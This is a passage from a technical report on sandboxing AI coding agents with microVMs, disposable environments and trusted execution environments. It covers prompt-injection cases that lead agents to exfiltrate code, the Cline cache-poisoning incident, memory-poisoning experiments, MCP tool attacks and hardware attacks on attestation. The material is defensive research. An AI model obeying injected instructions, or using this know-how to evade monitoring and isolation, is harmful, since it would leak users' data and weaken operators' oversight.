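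Agache and colleagues state that no single layer can prevent all these attacks. For servers shared by several customers, they recommend disabling SMT, enabling the kernel's and processor's countermeasures, and turning off features that let guests share memory pages or files. AWS followed this advice on Lambda. The change altered the timing of some programs and exposed small bugs in AWS's own software and in a widely used library. Disabling SMT also reduces computing capacity, and the halved compute on some Nitro Sandboxes instances is probably another form of the same loss.

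A virtual machine boundary does not reliably prevent data leaks and can even make them possible. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparative study of five isolation engines, cites a 2023 experiment by Weissman and colleagues in which one variant of a known attack leaked data between Firecracker microVMs but did not work on the bare machine. Operators therefore cannot assume that countermeasures protecting the host's own programs also protect its guests.

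Cloud providers can avoid much of the problem by how they assign hardware. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* states that different customers' instances never share threads on the same core or the two cache levels closest to it. The guarantee omits the larger cache that many cores share. Customers who want to exclude other tenants entirely can rent a dedicated host, which costs more because nobody else uses its idle capacity.

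How much of this a company needs depends on who else uses the machine. *AI Code Sandboxes* leaves such leaks out of its comparison because it assumes a single operator with no foreign tenants. A company that runs only its own agents on its own servers can reasonably do the same, unless those agents hold different customers' secrets and are therefore tenants to one another.

### Access that the agent already has

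A coding agent inside a flawless microVM, with no shared folders and a dedicated processor, would still have its repository token. If a prompt injection in a document causes the agent to copy the company's source code to an attacker's server, the guest kernel opens each file normally, the virtual network card passes the packets to the host, and the host forwards them. The attack doesn't breach the microVM's isolation because it uses only the files and connection that the company provided.

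Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) notes that containers and microVMs restrict what an agent can reach, but not how it uses a tool that is already inside. Cross lists outgoing network calls among the things Nitro Sandboxes does not stop. Damage may also occur outside the sandbox. An agent with a database password can delete the database from inside a perfectly isolated microVM, and deleting the microVM afterwards will not restore the database.

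A stronger boundary can make misuse harder to recognize from outside. A container's host can detect that a process opened a particular file and then connected to a particular address, while a microVM's monitor handles numbered disk sectors and network packets, whose contents are usually encrypted. This small interface makes a microVM hard to escape, but it carries almost no information about what the agent is doing. A company that wants to permit one pull request and refuse another therefore has to make that decision somewhere other than the monitor.

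## Disposable environments: creation, saved state and deletion

The longer a microVM runs, the longer an attacker can use whatever they plant in it. Suppose the coding agent installs a malicious package on Monday that leaves a background process running. If Tuesday's job uses the same guest, that process can read Tuesday's files and token, however well the guest is isolated from the host. Giving each job its own disposable environment prevents this.

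### From image to deletion

The operator starts from an image, which contains the operating system and tools that the job needs. Images usually have names such as "python:3.12", and whoever controls a name can later attach it to different content. The operator can prevent this by pinning the image to its digest, a hash that changes if any byte of the image changes. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source agent sandbox that pins its guest kernel and its copy of Firecracker in the same way. The program contains the expected hashes and installs nothing if a download doesn't match them.

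A digest proves only that the image is the one somebody chose. If the image contained a bad package when it was chosen, every copy will contain it too. The build environment checks in SLSA, a standard for securing software builds, have the same limit because they assume that the software that comes with the image is fully trusted. Pinning also preserves known flaws, so the operator has to rebuild the image and update the digest whenever a patch comes out.

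Copying a multi-gigabyte image for every job would be slow, so operators mount one read-only copy and give each job an empty writable layer on top of it. When a program reads a file, the file system looks in the writable layer first and then in the base. When a program changes a file in the base, the file system copies it into the writable layer and changes the copy, a technique called copy-on-write. Any number of jobs can share the base because none of them can alter it. Copy-on-write usually adds little overhead, but *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that Linux's standard layered file system may copy an entire file for a small edit, which adds much more overhead if the file is a large database.

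Ghosh uses two of these stacks, one for the operating system and one for the project. The operating system's writable layer is held in memory and is lost with the microVM. The project's base disk leaves out Git's internal directory and any credential files, and its writable layer ends up containing exactly what the job changed.

When the job is done, the host exports the result, stops the microVM and deletes its disks. Stopping and deleting are separate commands in this sandbox, and the host keeps a directory for each job with its workspace disks, console log and saved patch. If an operator's scripts only stop environments, customers' source code may accumulate on the host.

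### What deletion removes

Deleting an environment removes planted programs, altered tools, scheduled tasks, tokens left in files and anything a previous user left behind. Its main advantage over cleaning a machine is that nobody has to find these things first. A single change missed during cleaning can let the attacker back in.

Replacing an environment more often limits how many jobs a compromise can expose. Suppose 50 jobs share one environment, a compromise is equally likely to begin at any of them, and it lasts until the operator deletes the environment. A compromise that begins at job *k* exposes that job and all later ones, or 51 − *k* jobs, which averages 25.5. With one environment per job, a compromise exposes one job. For *n* jobs per environment the average is (*n* + 1)/2, so an operator who can replace the environment only every five jobs still reduces the average to three.

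The calculation favors the shared environment because it assumes finished jobs leave nothing behind. If their files remain, the attacker can read those too, and all 50 jobs are exposed.

Disposal does not make a compromise less likely to begin. If each job independently has a 1 percent chance of starting one, a shared environment exposes about 10.9 of the 50 jobs on average, and separate environments expose 0.5. But the jobs may not be independent, because if all 50 read the same poisoned README, the attacker gets another chance in every environment.

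### Caches

Deleting an environment cannot recall data that the agent has already sent or undo a change that somebody has accepted, and it does not erase storage that the environment shared with others. An early version of SLSA's requirements lists ephemeral and isolated environments as separate items. The distinction matters because a new machine can still load files that a compromised one saved.

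In early 2026, Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, learned that an attack can spread from one temporary machine to another through a shared cache. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that the company had set up an AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. Each run used a temporary machine that could read the code but not change it. However, anyone could file a report, the agent could run shell commands, and its machine shared a cache with the nightly release job. An attacker who got the agent to run code could crowd out the legitimate cache entries and replace them with altered ones. The release job would then load those onto its clean machine, where it held the tokens for publishing Cline's software.

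The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1 and published it on February 9, after getting no response. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong publishing token. On February 17 somebody used the token that still worked to publish a version of Cline that installed an extra program on users' computers. The program was harmless, and the version stayed available for about eight hours.

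Nx's *Build Cache Poisoning via Untrusted Pull Requests* warns of a similar problem in build caches that companies host in shared storage, where anyone allowed to open a pull request can get altered build outputs into production. Encrypting the cache does not help if the compromised job produces the bad file before the encryption step. The remedy is to let untrusted jobs write only to a cache that privileged jobs never read. Cline went further and removed caching from all workflows that handle publishing credentials, which makes builds somewhat slower.

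### Poisoned memory

Many agents keep notes between jobs, such as a user's preferences or how to run a project's tests. The memory system usually stores these notes outside the sandbox and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. A poisoned note can therefore influence an agent even when its environment and context are new.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers had agents work through sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and added an attacker's text to a single tool result in the first session. Every later session began with a fresh context and whatever the memory system retrieved. In sequences confined to one type of work, four of the five memory systems stored some version of the text nearly every time. The agent then did what the attacker wanted in 8 to 21 percent of later tasks, depending on the memory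 system. When the researchers tuned the text to each system, the range was 9 to 46 percent.

The differences between systems come largely from retrieval. One system, Graphiti, kept the attacker's text word for word in at least one run, but its searches returned short facts that left out the instruction. A long history also makes the attack less effective. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the attack succeeded in at most about 5 percent of later tasks. Even so, with another system, Memora, it succeeded at least once in 45 percent of the runs.

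Deleting the original poisoned note may not be enough, because an agent that acts on it can write a new note about what it did, which becomes another copy. With the tuned text and a system called A-MEM, these later copies appeared in about 63 percent of the sessions that retrieved any poison.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false memories about a user, and that these memories could take effect after the original content was gone. Defenses that relied on prompting worked inconsistently. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that writing and retrieving memories aggressively helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. For the coding agent, the safest choice is to delete its memory along with the environment, since the repository already records most of what the next job needs. If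 an agent needs memory, the operator can record the source of each note and prevent jobs that read strangers' text from writing to the memory of jobs with more authority.

### Warm pools, snapshots and suspension

Creating a new environment for each job adds startup time to every job. A microVM boots quickly, but the software inside it may take longer to be ready. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), a paper from AWS, reports that loading and initializing a customer's code on Lambda frequently took up to 60 seconds. Operators can hide part of this delay with a warm pool, like the spare microVMs that Lambda keeps running. Each environment in the pool still serves a single job and is then replaced, but the operator pays for the memory that spare environments use while idle.

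A snapshot is a saved copy of a guest's memory and disk, from which new guests can continue. In AWS's experiments, restoring one took as little as 4 milliseconds. For its Lambda MicroVMs service, AWS starts a microVM, follows the customer's installation steps, launches the application and takes a snapshot that includes the running processes. Each later microVM resumes from that snapshot with the application already running. If a malicious package started a process during the build, every later microVM has that process too, and deleting one microVM does not remove the process from the next. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* (2026) gives a maximum of 32 GB of memory and 32 GB of disk for each microVM.

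A customer can also suspend an idle microVM, which in AWS's example happens after 15 minutes without traffic. AWS then saves its memory and disk, stops charging for compute and resumes it when the next request arrives. AWS limits a microVM's lifespan to eight hours, including suspended time, and a terminated microVM cannot be restarted.

Suspending a microVM preserves any implant in it, and the implant resumes along with the application. If a company gives an employee one microVM for the day and the employee assigns the agent 20 tasks, all 20 share an environment. An implant that is equally likely to arrive during any of them will be present for an average of 10.5 tasks, including the one in which it arrives. The microVM's eight-hour limit guarantees that the implant eventually disappears, but it can steal a token in seconds.

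Agents also use saved state to undo their own work. A coding agent may try several fixes for a bug, and to abandon one it must restore both the files and the running processes. If only the files are restored, a process may still rely on a library that no longer exists. Dong and colleagues found that a step in such a search changed about 12 percent of the process memory and 0.005 percent of the files, so saving everything is wasteful. Their system freezes the current writable layer, adds a new one above it and keeps a frozen copy of the process to duplicate later. It saved a state in 10.8 milliseconds and restored one in 1.9 milliseconds, compared with 1,072 and 425 milliseconds for E2B, which they hosted themselves.

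At that speed an operator could save a state before every risky step, and return to it if the agent turns out to have read something malicious. Returning to an old state can be dangerous, though, because it may contain permissions that have since been withdrawn. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that checks permissions again when it starts a new process from a saved state, and drops any that have expired or been revoked. The system also keeps its audit records when it restores a state, so an agent cannot erase its history by going back.

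### When copies are too similar

Restoring many guests from one snapshot duplicates data that should be unique, such as identifiers and the state of random number generators. A program usually gets its random numbers from a generator that starts with an unpredictable seed and computes the numbers from it by a fixed formula. Two guests that resume with the same generator state will produce the same numbers. If each then creates an encryption key, the keys can be identical, and a customer who controls one guest can work out the other guest's key. Duplicate identifiers cause errors that are harder to notice, such as a database treating two different requests as one.

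Some encryption methods also need a nonce, a number that the program must never use twice with the same key. AES-GCM, one of the most common, loses its security if a program reuses a nonce, and two clones of a running program can easily use the same one. Any secrets in memory when the operator takes the snapshot are saved to a file on storage and copied into every guest restored from it.

Part of the solution is to notify the guest that it is a copy. Many virtual machine monitors provide an identifier called VMGenID, which UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies as 128 random bits. It changes when somebody restores or clones the machine but stays the same through a pause or a reboot. When the guest's kernel detects a new value, it can reseed its random number generator, and programs that get all their random numbers from the kernel are then safe.

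Programs that run their own random number generator are harder to fix. *Entropy for Clones*, part of Firecracker's documentation, says there is no generic solution for them. Linux 6.8 and later can notify programs of a new identifier, but AWS's *#SnapSafety* (2024) notes that cryptographic libraries have no event loop to receive the notice.

AWS's *Working with snapshots* therefore advises customers to create identifiers and secrets after the microVM starts, using a hook that runs before it accepts traffic, and to choose libraries that take their randomness from the kernel. AWS supplies a patched version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. These measures do not cover a value that a program generates before the snapshot and uses afterwards. An operator can avoid most of these problems by taking the snapshot before the environment receives any secret or begins any customer's work.

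### Getting the work out

The coding agent's fix has to leave the environment before deletion, which also gives an attacker a way out. A patch, a text file listing the changes, avoids the dangers of a shared folder because a program outside the sandbox can examine it before it is applied.

Ghosh's sandbox has the guest produce this patch from the workspace's writable layer. The host treats the patch as hostile, like any other message from a guest. A strict parser reads it, and the host then checks that Git interprets it the same way. Automated testing found a patch that the parser read as an ordinary creation or deletion, but Git read as a change to a file called "dev/null". An attacker could exploit such a difference to get a change applied other than the one that was approved.

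The host next builds the changed files in a scratch directory, with the user's Git settings turned off so that the patch cannot trigger the user's own programs. It submits each file to a policy check and writes nothing to the developer's copy unless every file passes. Before writing, it confirms that this copy has not changed in the meantime. It then writes each file itself and refuses any path that runs through a symbolic link, which could lead outside the project. If a write fails halfway, the tool lists what it has written but does not undo it.

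Some files need special consent because they control what other programs do:

| Kind of file | Examples | What a malicious change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Build automation | GitHub workflows, commit hook settings | Run code on the build server or at the next commit |
| Git settings | .gitattributes, .gitmodules | Alter how Git processes files or where it fetches code |
| Settings for the next session | .envrc, editor tasks, development container files | Run commands when a developer opens the project |
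| Credential files | .npmrc, private keys | Redirect package downloads or replace a key |

The list leaves out AGENTS.md, whose instructions later agents will trust, and package.json, which can also contain commands that run during installation. The unauthorized Cline release changed only package.json. Adding that file to the list would be safer, but agents edit it whenever they add a library, and developers who have to consent every day may stop reading the requests. A checker could ask for consent only when the installation commands change.

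A list of file names can't catch harmful code in an ordinary source file, and somebody has to run that code to test it. Ghosh's example for GitHub therefore splits the work into three jobs. The first runs the agent in the sandbox, the second tests the agent's code without access to secrets, and the third holds the token for writing to the repository but runs none of the repository's code. The sandbox stopped all of Ghosh's scripted attacks, but Ghosh has not yet tested it with a capable agent trying to get a bad change through.

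### Agents that run for days

An agent migrating a large codebase may work for a week, much longer than operators would want to keep a disposable environment. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company handled this in its hosted service. Anthropic first put the harness, the session's log and the sandbox in one container, so the session was lost if the container failed. It then moved the harness and the log outside the container. If a sandbox fails now, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, which can request a new sandbox. Sessions also no longer wait for a container they may not need, which cut the median delay before the first output by roughly 60 percent.

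With this design, a week-long task can use dozens of short-lived sandboxes if the agent regularly saves its work outside them. But the log keeps everything the agent has read. If that includes an injected instruction, the harness can feed it to the model again even after the sandbox is replaced. An operator who discovers the injection has to replace the sandbox and either resume from a point in the log before the injection or start a new session.

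### Evidence after deletion

Deleting an environment makes an attack harder to investigate because it destroys the attacker's files and processes. In *Clinejection*, Khan (writing as adnanthekhan) describes suspicious failures in the logs of Cline's release jobs from January 31 to February 3. The failures matched the traces of a known cache-poisoning tool, and Khan concluded that someone had apparently poisoned the cache. The logs did not show how the intruder got in, though the bug-sorting agent was the most obvious route. Cline could still check its published packages against the source code because both were stored outside the temporary machines.

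A log kept outside the environment preserves much of the evidence of what happened inside it. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* says that its record of model calls, tool calls and results is enough to reconstruct a whole run. Such a record shows that the agent installed a package, but not what the package did afterwards that didn't appear in a tool result. An investigator needs the environment's disk or memory to find that out.

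The operator can save an environment's disk and memory before deleting it. If the base image is pinned, this requires only the writable layer and a memory snapshot. But these copies contain the tokens and customer data that deletion was supposed to remove, and keeping them for every job would bring back much of the risk. A sensible policy is therefore to pause an environment when an alarm goes off, save an encrypted copy and delete that copy after a fixed period. Ghosh's sandbox lets its operator pause a suspicious microVM without destroying it. If an attack sets off no alarm, deleting the environment will still destroy most of the evidence. To reduce this loss, operators can keep every writable layer for a day or two, which is less dangerous if the tokens inside have already expired.

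## Trusted execution environments and attestation

Saving a microVM's memory helps an investigator after an attack, but it also lets a hostile cloud operator copy the agent's secrets. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this by protecting the guest from the host, the reverse of what a sandbox usually does. The host still starts the guest, gives it processor time and carries its network packets, but can't read the guest's memory.

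*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes this as a division of roles. The cloud provider runs the chip, a processor vendor such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data. The customer still has to trust the vendor. Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, would remove that need, but Forough and colleagues estimate that such cryptographic methods make computation 100 to 10,000 times slower. A one-second model response would then take between 100 seconds and nearly three hours.

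### Keeping the host out of memory

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's server processors protect a whole virtual machine from its hypervisor. The design assumes the hypervisor is hostile and has all its usual powers over the machine. A small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, runs its own firmware and manages the encryption keys.

When a confidential VM starts, the Secure Processor generates a random key for it and loads the key into the memory controller through a connection that the hypervisor cannot use. The memory controller encrypts what the guest writes to memory and decrypts it when the guest reads it back. The memory modules therefore hold the repository token only as ciphertext, although it is readable inside the processor. The processor also encrypts the guest's registers whenever the hypervisor takes over, because they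 may contain part of the token.

Encryption alone does not prevent tampering. The hypervisor controls the table that maps the guest's memory addresses to physical memory, so it could replace a page with an older encrypted copy, which would still decrypt correctly. If that page held the list of commands the agent may run, the old copy might include one that the company has since removed. SEV-SNP guards against this with the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each page of physical memory and the guest address it belongs to. The processor checks the Reverse Map Table during memory accesses, blocks the hypervisor from writing to the guest's pages, and raises a fault that the guest can detect if the hypervisor has changed a mapping.

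These protections cover only what is inside the processor and the encrypted memory. The host can still shut the guest down, and it can observe when the guest runs and how it uses shared caches. The guest has to encrypt its own disk and network connections. The disk key cannot be in the image, because the host handles the image before launch. Somebody outside the cloud has to send the key after checking that the recipient is the right software in a genuine TEE.

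### From measurement to key release

Attestation provides that check. Suppose the company keeps its secrets on a server of its own. The coding agent's confidential VM obtains the disk key and the repository token as follows:

1. As the host loads the guest's initial image, the Secure Processor computes a hash of it, called the launch measurement.
2. The guest starts, generates a key pair and asks the company's server for a challenge, a random number that the server will accept only once.
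3. The guest passes the challenge and a hash of its public key to the Secure Processor. The Secure Processor combines them with the launch measurement, the launch settings and the firmware version, and signs the resulting report. The signing key derives from secrets that AMD built into the chip during manufacture.
4. The server checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the measurement, settings and firmware version with the values it expects. It also confirms that the challenge is the one it just sent.
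5. If everything matches, the server encrypts the secrets so that only the holder of the guest's private key can read them, and sends them.

Without the challenge, an attacker who had stolen a guest's private key could keep presenting that guest's old report. After every patch, the company must add the new measurement to the list of expected measurements and remove the old one. Otherwise, a malicious host could start the unpatched image and still receive the secrets.

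A client can receive a valid attestation report and still send its data to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption protocol that secures most web traffic. An attestation report shows what software a server is running, but not which server it is or where it is located. An attacker who has compromised one machine can therefore silently divert a connection meant for another, so that the client verifies the legitimate server but encrypts its data for the compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. The IETF, an internet standards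 body, is now adding formal verification to its work on the protocol.

### Comparing the platforms

Forough and colleagues compare the main TEE platforms and conclude that none suits every use. All require trust in the vendor's chip and firmware, but they differ in how much other software is inside the trust boundary.

| Platform | What it protects | Other trusted software | GPU coverage | Availability |
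|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program, called an enclave | The code in the enclave | None | Widely deployed, with mature tools |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | The guest's operating system and everything that runs with its privileges | None alone, but it can be paired with a confidential GPU | Current Intel servers and cloud services |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | As for TDX | None alone, but Omega pairs it with an NVIDIA H100 | Mature, and common in cloud services |
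| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, called a realm | The guest's operating system, with less firmware beneath it | None for separate server GPUs | Mostly research prototypes |
| NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode | GPU memory and computation | The CPU's TEE and the GPU driver inside it | Full | Data centers, since 2023 |

The small boundary of SGX suits a component that does one thing, such as holding a signing key. SGX is a poor fit for a coding agent because it limits protected memory, and the agent needs a shell, a package manager and whatever else the task requires. An agent can run in a TDX or SEV-SNP guest with few changes, but a flaw in the guest's kernel can expose everything in the guest. According to a 2025 survey by the market research firm IDC, cited by Forough and colleagues, 18 percent of organizations had confidential computing in production and another 57 percent were testing it.

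A TEE around the agent does not protect what the agent sends to its model. Each prompt may contain the company's source code, which the server's operator can read if the model runs on an ordinary GPU server. A confidential GPU extends the TEE's protection to data processed on the GPU. The guest and the GPU authenticate each other and agree on a key. The guest then encrypts data before sending it to the GPU, which decrypts it in a protected region of its own memory. Unmitigated Risk dates the first such H100 systems to 2023 and Google's version for its managed Kubernetes service to May 2025.

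Running a large model in a TEE slows it modestly. Forough and colleagues cite benchmarks in which confidential mode reduced throughput by 4 to 8 percent, with smaller losses when the GPU handled more requests at once. But most of these tests used models of up to 70 billion parameters, and nobody has carefully measured how agents affect each other when many share one GPU. Some developers have tried to avoid the slowdown by keeping only a model's sensitive layers inside a TEE. A 2026 attack on a widely used shortcut for this approach recovered the hidden weights of an 8-billion-parameter model in about six minutes.

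Agents in separate confidential VMs cannot share protected memory under AMD SEV-SNP, because it encrypts each VM with a different key. They must encrypt and copy each message instead, so agents that exchange a lot of data need to run in the same VM, which then has to isolate them from each other. In CAEC, a research system for Arm CCA, two realms (CCA's confidential VMs) that had verified each other shared memory directly, using up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than sharing by encryption.

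### Omega: many agents in one confidential VM

In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) measured the overhead of the simpler design, one confidential VM per agent. Each VM took about 18 seconds to boot, and SEV-SNP allows only about 500 on a host. In a simulation of 10,000 agents using 12 hours of request records from Microsoft's Azure, one request in a hundred waited more than 38 seconds for its agent to be scheduled, over 22 times as long as with containers.

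Their system, Omega, puts many agents in one confidential VM. SEV-SNP lets a guest divide itself into privilege levels, and the Reverse Map Table records what each level may do with each page of memory. Omega's design uses three levels:

| Level | Software | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (highest) | Trusted monitor | Measures other software as it loads and sets the lower levels' memory permissions |
| 1 | Agent platform and orchestrator | Starts agents, handles all their input and output, checks their requests and keeps the logs |
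| 2 | Agents and the model service | Do the work, with no direct access to the network |

An agent hijacked by prompt injection cannot rewrite the policy checks, because their code and data belong to a more privileged level. All agents run at level 2, so the levels do not separate them from one another. Instead, the platform gives each agent its own page tables, as an ordinary operating system does for processes. The platform is built on Linux, so a serious flaw in it could expose every agent in the virtual machine. Airlock, by contrast, uses two confidential VMs.

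The model runs on an H100 GPU assigned to the same virtual machine and set to confidential mode. Before using the GPU, the platform checks the GPU's own attestation report and sets up an encrypted channel. Prompts and responses therefore stay inside protected memory on their way to and from the model.

#### Attesting only what changes

A complete attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent's code, so Omega measures these parts once and stores the results in protected memory. For each task, it measures only the user's input, the policy and the result, which takes about 0.2 seconds, and combines the new measurements with the stored ones in a single report. In the coding example, the company could confirm which model and which agent image produced a patch.

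Bodea and colleagues checked this protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks by someone who controls the whole network. They proved that if a user accepts a report, the result came from a genuine Omega instance. The proof assumes that the reports from AMD's and NVIDIA's hardware are sound.

#### Policies and sealed logs

A user's policy can limit which tools an agent calls, with what arguments and how many times, or require the user's approval. For example, it can stop an agent from writing to .bashrc, a file of commands that run when the user opens a shell. Omega translates the policy into rules for Open Policy Agent, an existing policy engine, and checks every tool call and every message to another agent against them before forwarding it. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5 percent of the time for a model request.

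The orchestrator also logs each agent's requests and the policy decisions, and returns the relevant entries with the result. Because the disk belongs to the untrusted host, Omega encrypts what it stores there and numbers it with a trusted counter. If the host restores an older copy of the agent's memory, its number no longer matches the counter.

#### Speed and density

| Measure | Compared with one confidential VM per agent | Compared with one container per agent |
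|---|---|---|
| Agent startup | 181.2 times faster | 3.3 times slower |
| Peak memory | 10.55 times less | 1.54 GiB more in total |
| Time per agent turn | 5 to 20 percent less | 36 percent more on average |
| Longest 1 percent of scheduling delays (simulated) | About 20 times shorter | Similar |

Omega starts an agent in about a tenth of a second because the agent's virtual machine is already running. Messages between agents arrived three to seven times faster than over the web protocol that the other designs used. With an 8-billion-parameter model, Omega took 31 milliseconds to return the first token, while containers took 20. A user would not notice this difference in a task lasting minutes. The containers were faster partly because they ran with the GPU's confidential mode switched off.

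The prototype did not yet use the privilege levels or measure software during boot. The researchers timed a switch between levels separately and estimated that the switches would add at most 0.03 percent to a task's running time, which makes the speed results credible. But the main reason to put agents and the platform in one virtual machine is the isolation between them, and nobody has tested whether it would withstand an attack.

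#### Attacks on tool use

Bodea and colleagues tested the policies with an adapted version of MCPSecBench, a benchmark of attacks on agents that connect to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They placed malicious instructions in the agent's context to make it leak files, repeat a purchase, read forbidden files, use privileged tools or change the amount of a payment. The attacks succeeded 90 to 100 percent of the time without a policy, and none succeeded with Omega's policies.

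The researchers knew the attacks when they wrote the policies. The zero result therefore shows that Omega reliably enforces a suitable rule, but gives little idea of how often a user would have written that rule before knowing the attack. In the payment attack, the policy asked the user to confirm the transfer, so the protection depended on the user noticing the wrong amount.

Blocking an attack did not fully restore the agent's accuracy. One model chose the correct tool call for 99 percent of tasks in a clean context, 71 percent in a poisoned context and 81 percent in a poisoned context with the policy enforced. For the smallest model tested, the figures were 76, 18 and 27 percent. The policy helped because its error messages prompted the model to try something else, but the malicious text was still in the context.

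### What a valid report leaves open

A launch measurement, like an image's digest, identifies software but doesn't show whether it is trustworthy. A backdoored image therefore produces a valid report, as Asad and colleagues point out, and so do model weights poisoned during training. The company has to use other methods, such as code review and builds that others can reproduce, to establish that it can trust the measured software with its secrets.

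The report also does not show that a program is still in its original condition. In the coding example, the measurement covers the image from which the guest started. If the agent then installs a malicious package that takes over its process, the launch measurement stays the same, and the guest can keep requesting new reports that pass every check. A fresh challenge proves that the report is recent, but the measurement inside it still describes the guest at launch. Omega has the same limit. Its designers assume that a measured component behaves as expected, and they do not defend against its later compromise.

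A measurement can't show whether an agent's goals are good. When a README hijacks an agent inside a TEE, the model, harness and operating system are still the ones the company approved. Forough and colleagues similarly point out that an attested tool server can still return harmful text, because attestation confirms the server's identity but not the truth of its answers.

These gaps grow when agents delegate work. A user may verify the first agent, which verifies a second, which verifies a tool server. Each attestation report can be valid even if the task drifts from what the user asked for, because the original request exists only as text that every agent in the chain can alter. Forough and colleagues list such chains among the field's open problems. No current TEE combines these reports into one statement that also covers how much authority each agent passed on.

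A TEE makes a hijacked agent harder to investigate from outside, because pausing the guest and copying its memory yields only ciphertext. The company therefore needs logs from inside the boundary and should arrange for them before deployment. The host can still observe when the agent communicates, with which addresses and how much, and these patterns may reveal confidential business even when every message is encrypted.

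### Physical attacks on memory

Attestation is only as reliable as the hardware behind it, and researchers have repeatedly broken the security of that hardware since 2025. Several attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its socket, to access the encrypted traffic between the processor and the memory.

The encryption on these servers is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who can observe the traffic can recognize repeated values and, under the right conditions, work out a secret key. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to the need to protect more memory. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers avoided deterministic encryption but could protect only 512 MB, and the server version adopted it to protect a terabyte.

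WireTap exploited this on older servers with DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the key with which an SGX machine signs its attestation reports. With TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and to Intel TDX. They attacked a machine with Intel's highest trust rating and could then sign reports for software that ran without any protection. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU check by presenting a report from a different computer. AMD's newest processors hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but this did not help, because the interposer reads the ciphertext directly from the memory connection.

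Other interposers change the traffic. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, cost less than 50 euros. According to The Hacker News (2025), it redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, allowing the attacker to corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a $159 device for DDR5 that discards selected writes. The old data stays in place and decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot detect that it is out of date. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to give their own backdoored virtual machine the launch measurement of a legitimate one. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the effect on AMD's processors is more limited.

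### Software attacks by the host

A malicious host can also attack SEV-SNP without touching the hardware. StackWarp, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in January, lets the host run its own code inside the guest by manipulating a pointer that the guest's programs use to keep track of their work. Fabricked, which ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April, interferes with how the processor routes memory traffic during startup. According to Tom's Hardware, it gives the host full access to the guest's memory, works every time and can forge attestation reports. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* describes two more attacks from November 2026, Mior and Skyfall. Both let the host read a guest's data, and Mior also lets it change the data and forge an attestation report.

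| Attack | Assumption it broke | Access required | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | An address always leads to the same memory | Physical access to a DDR4 server | Intel: out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Ciphertext reveals nothing useful | Physical access to a DDR4 server | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | The same, on DDR5 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
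| StackWarp (2026) | The host cannot alter a running guest | Control of the host, with two threads per core enabled | AMD: microcode patches |
| Fabricked (2026) | The processor routes memory correctly from startup | Control of the host's software | AMD: firmware updates |
| DDRop (2026) | Memory returns the latest data | Brief physical access and control of the host's software | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
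| Skyfall (2026) | The host cannot read guest memory | Control of the hypervisor | AMD: microcode, with platform firmware planned for November |
| Mior (2026) | The host cannot read or change guest memory, or fake its report | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | AMD: firmware, with platform firmware planned for December |

AMD intends SEV-SNP to protect against a hostile hypervisor, so it patches the software attacks. Cloud customers cannot install these patches on the host, but they can refuse to release secrets to a machine whose attestation report shows old firmware. On first-generation SEV-SNP chips, however, that check may be worthless. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only extraction of the seed behind those chips' attestation keys, and Asad and colleagues note that this makes forged reports possible. A firmware update cannot replace a secret fixed at manufacture,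 so it is prudent to exclude that generation from the list of acceptable machines.

### How much physical access matters

Vendors say TEEs were never meant to stop interposers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the DDR5 attack does not change the company's earlier position on physical devices. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that AMD plans no firmware updates for TEE.fail and that Intel cannot fix its memory encryption with microcode. A full fix would require new hardware.

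De Meulemeester and colleagues object that customers buy confidential computing to protect their data even from the cloud provider, whose staff can physically access the machines. They mention dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders. Asad and colleagues note that the same company usually owns the building and runs the hypervisor, so the customer has to trust it as the building's owner while distrusting it as the hypervisor's operator.

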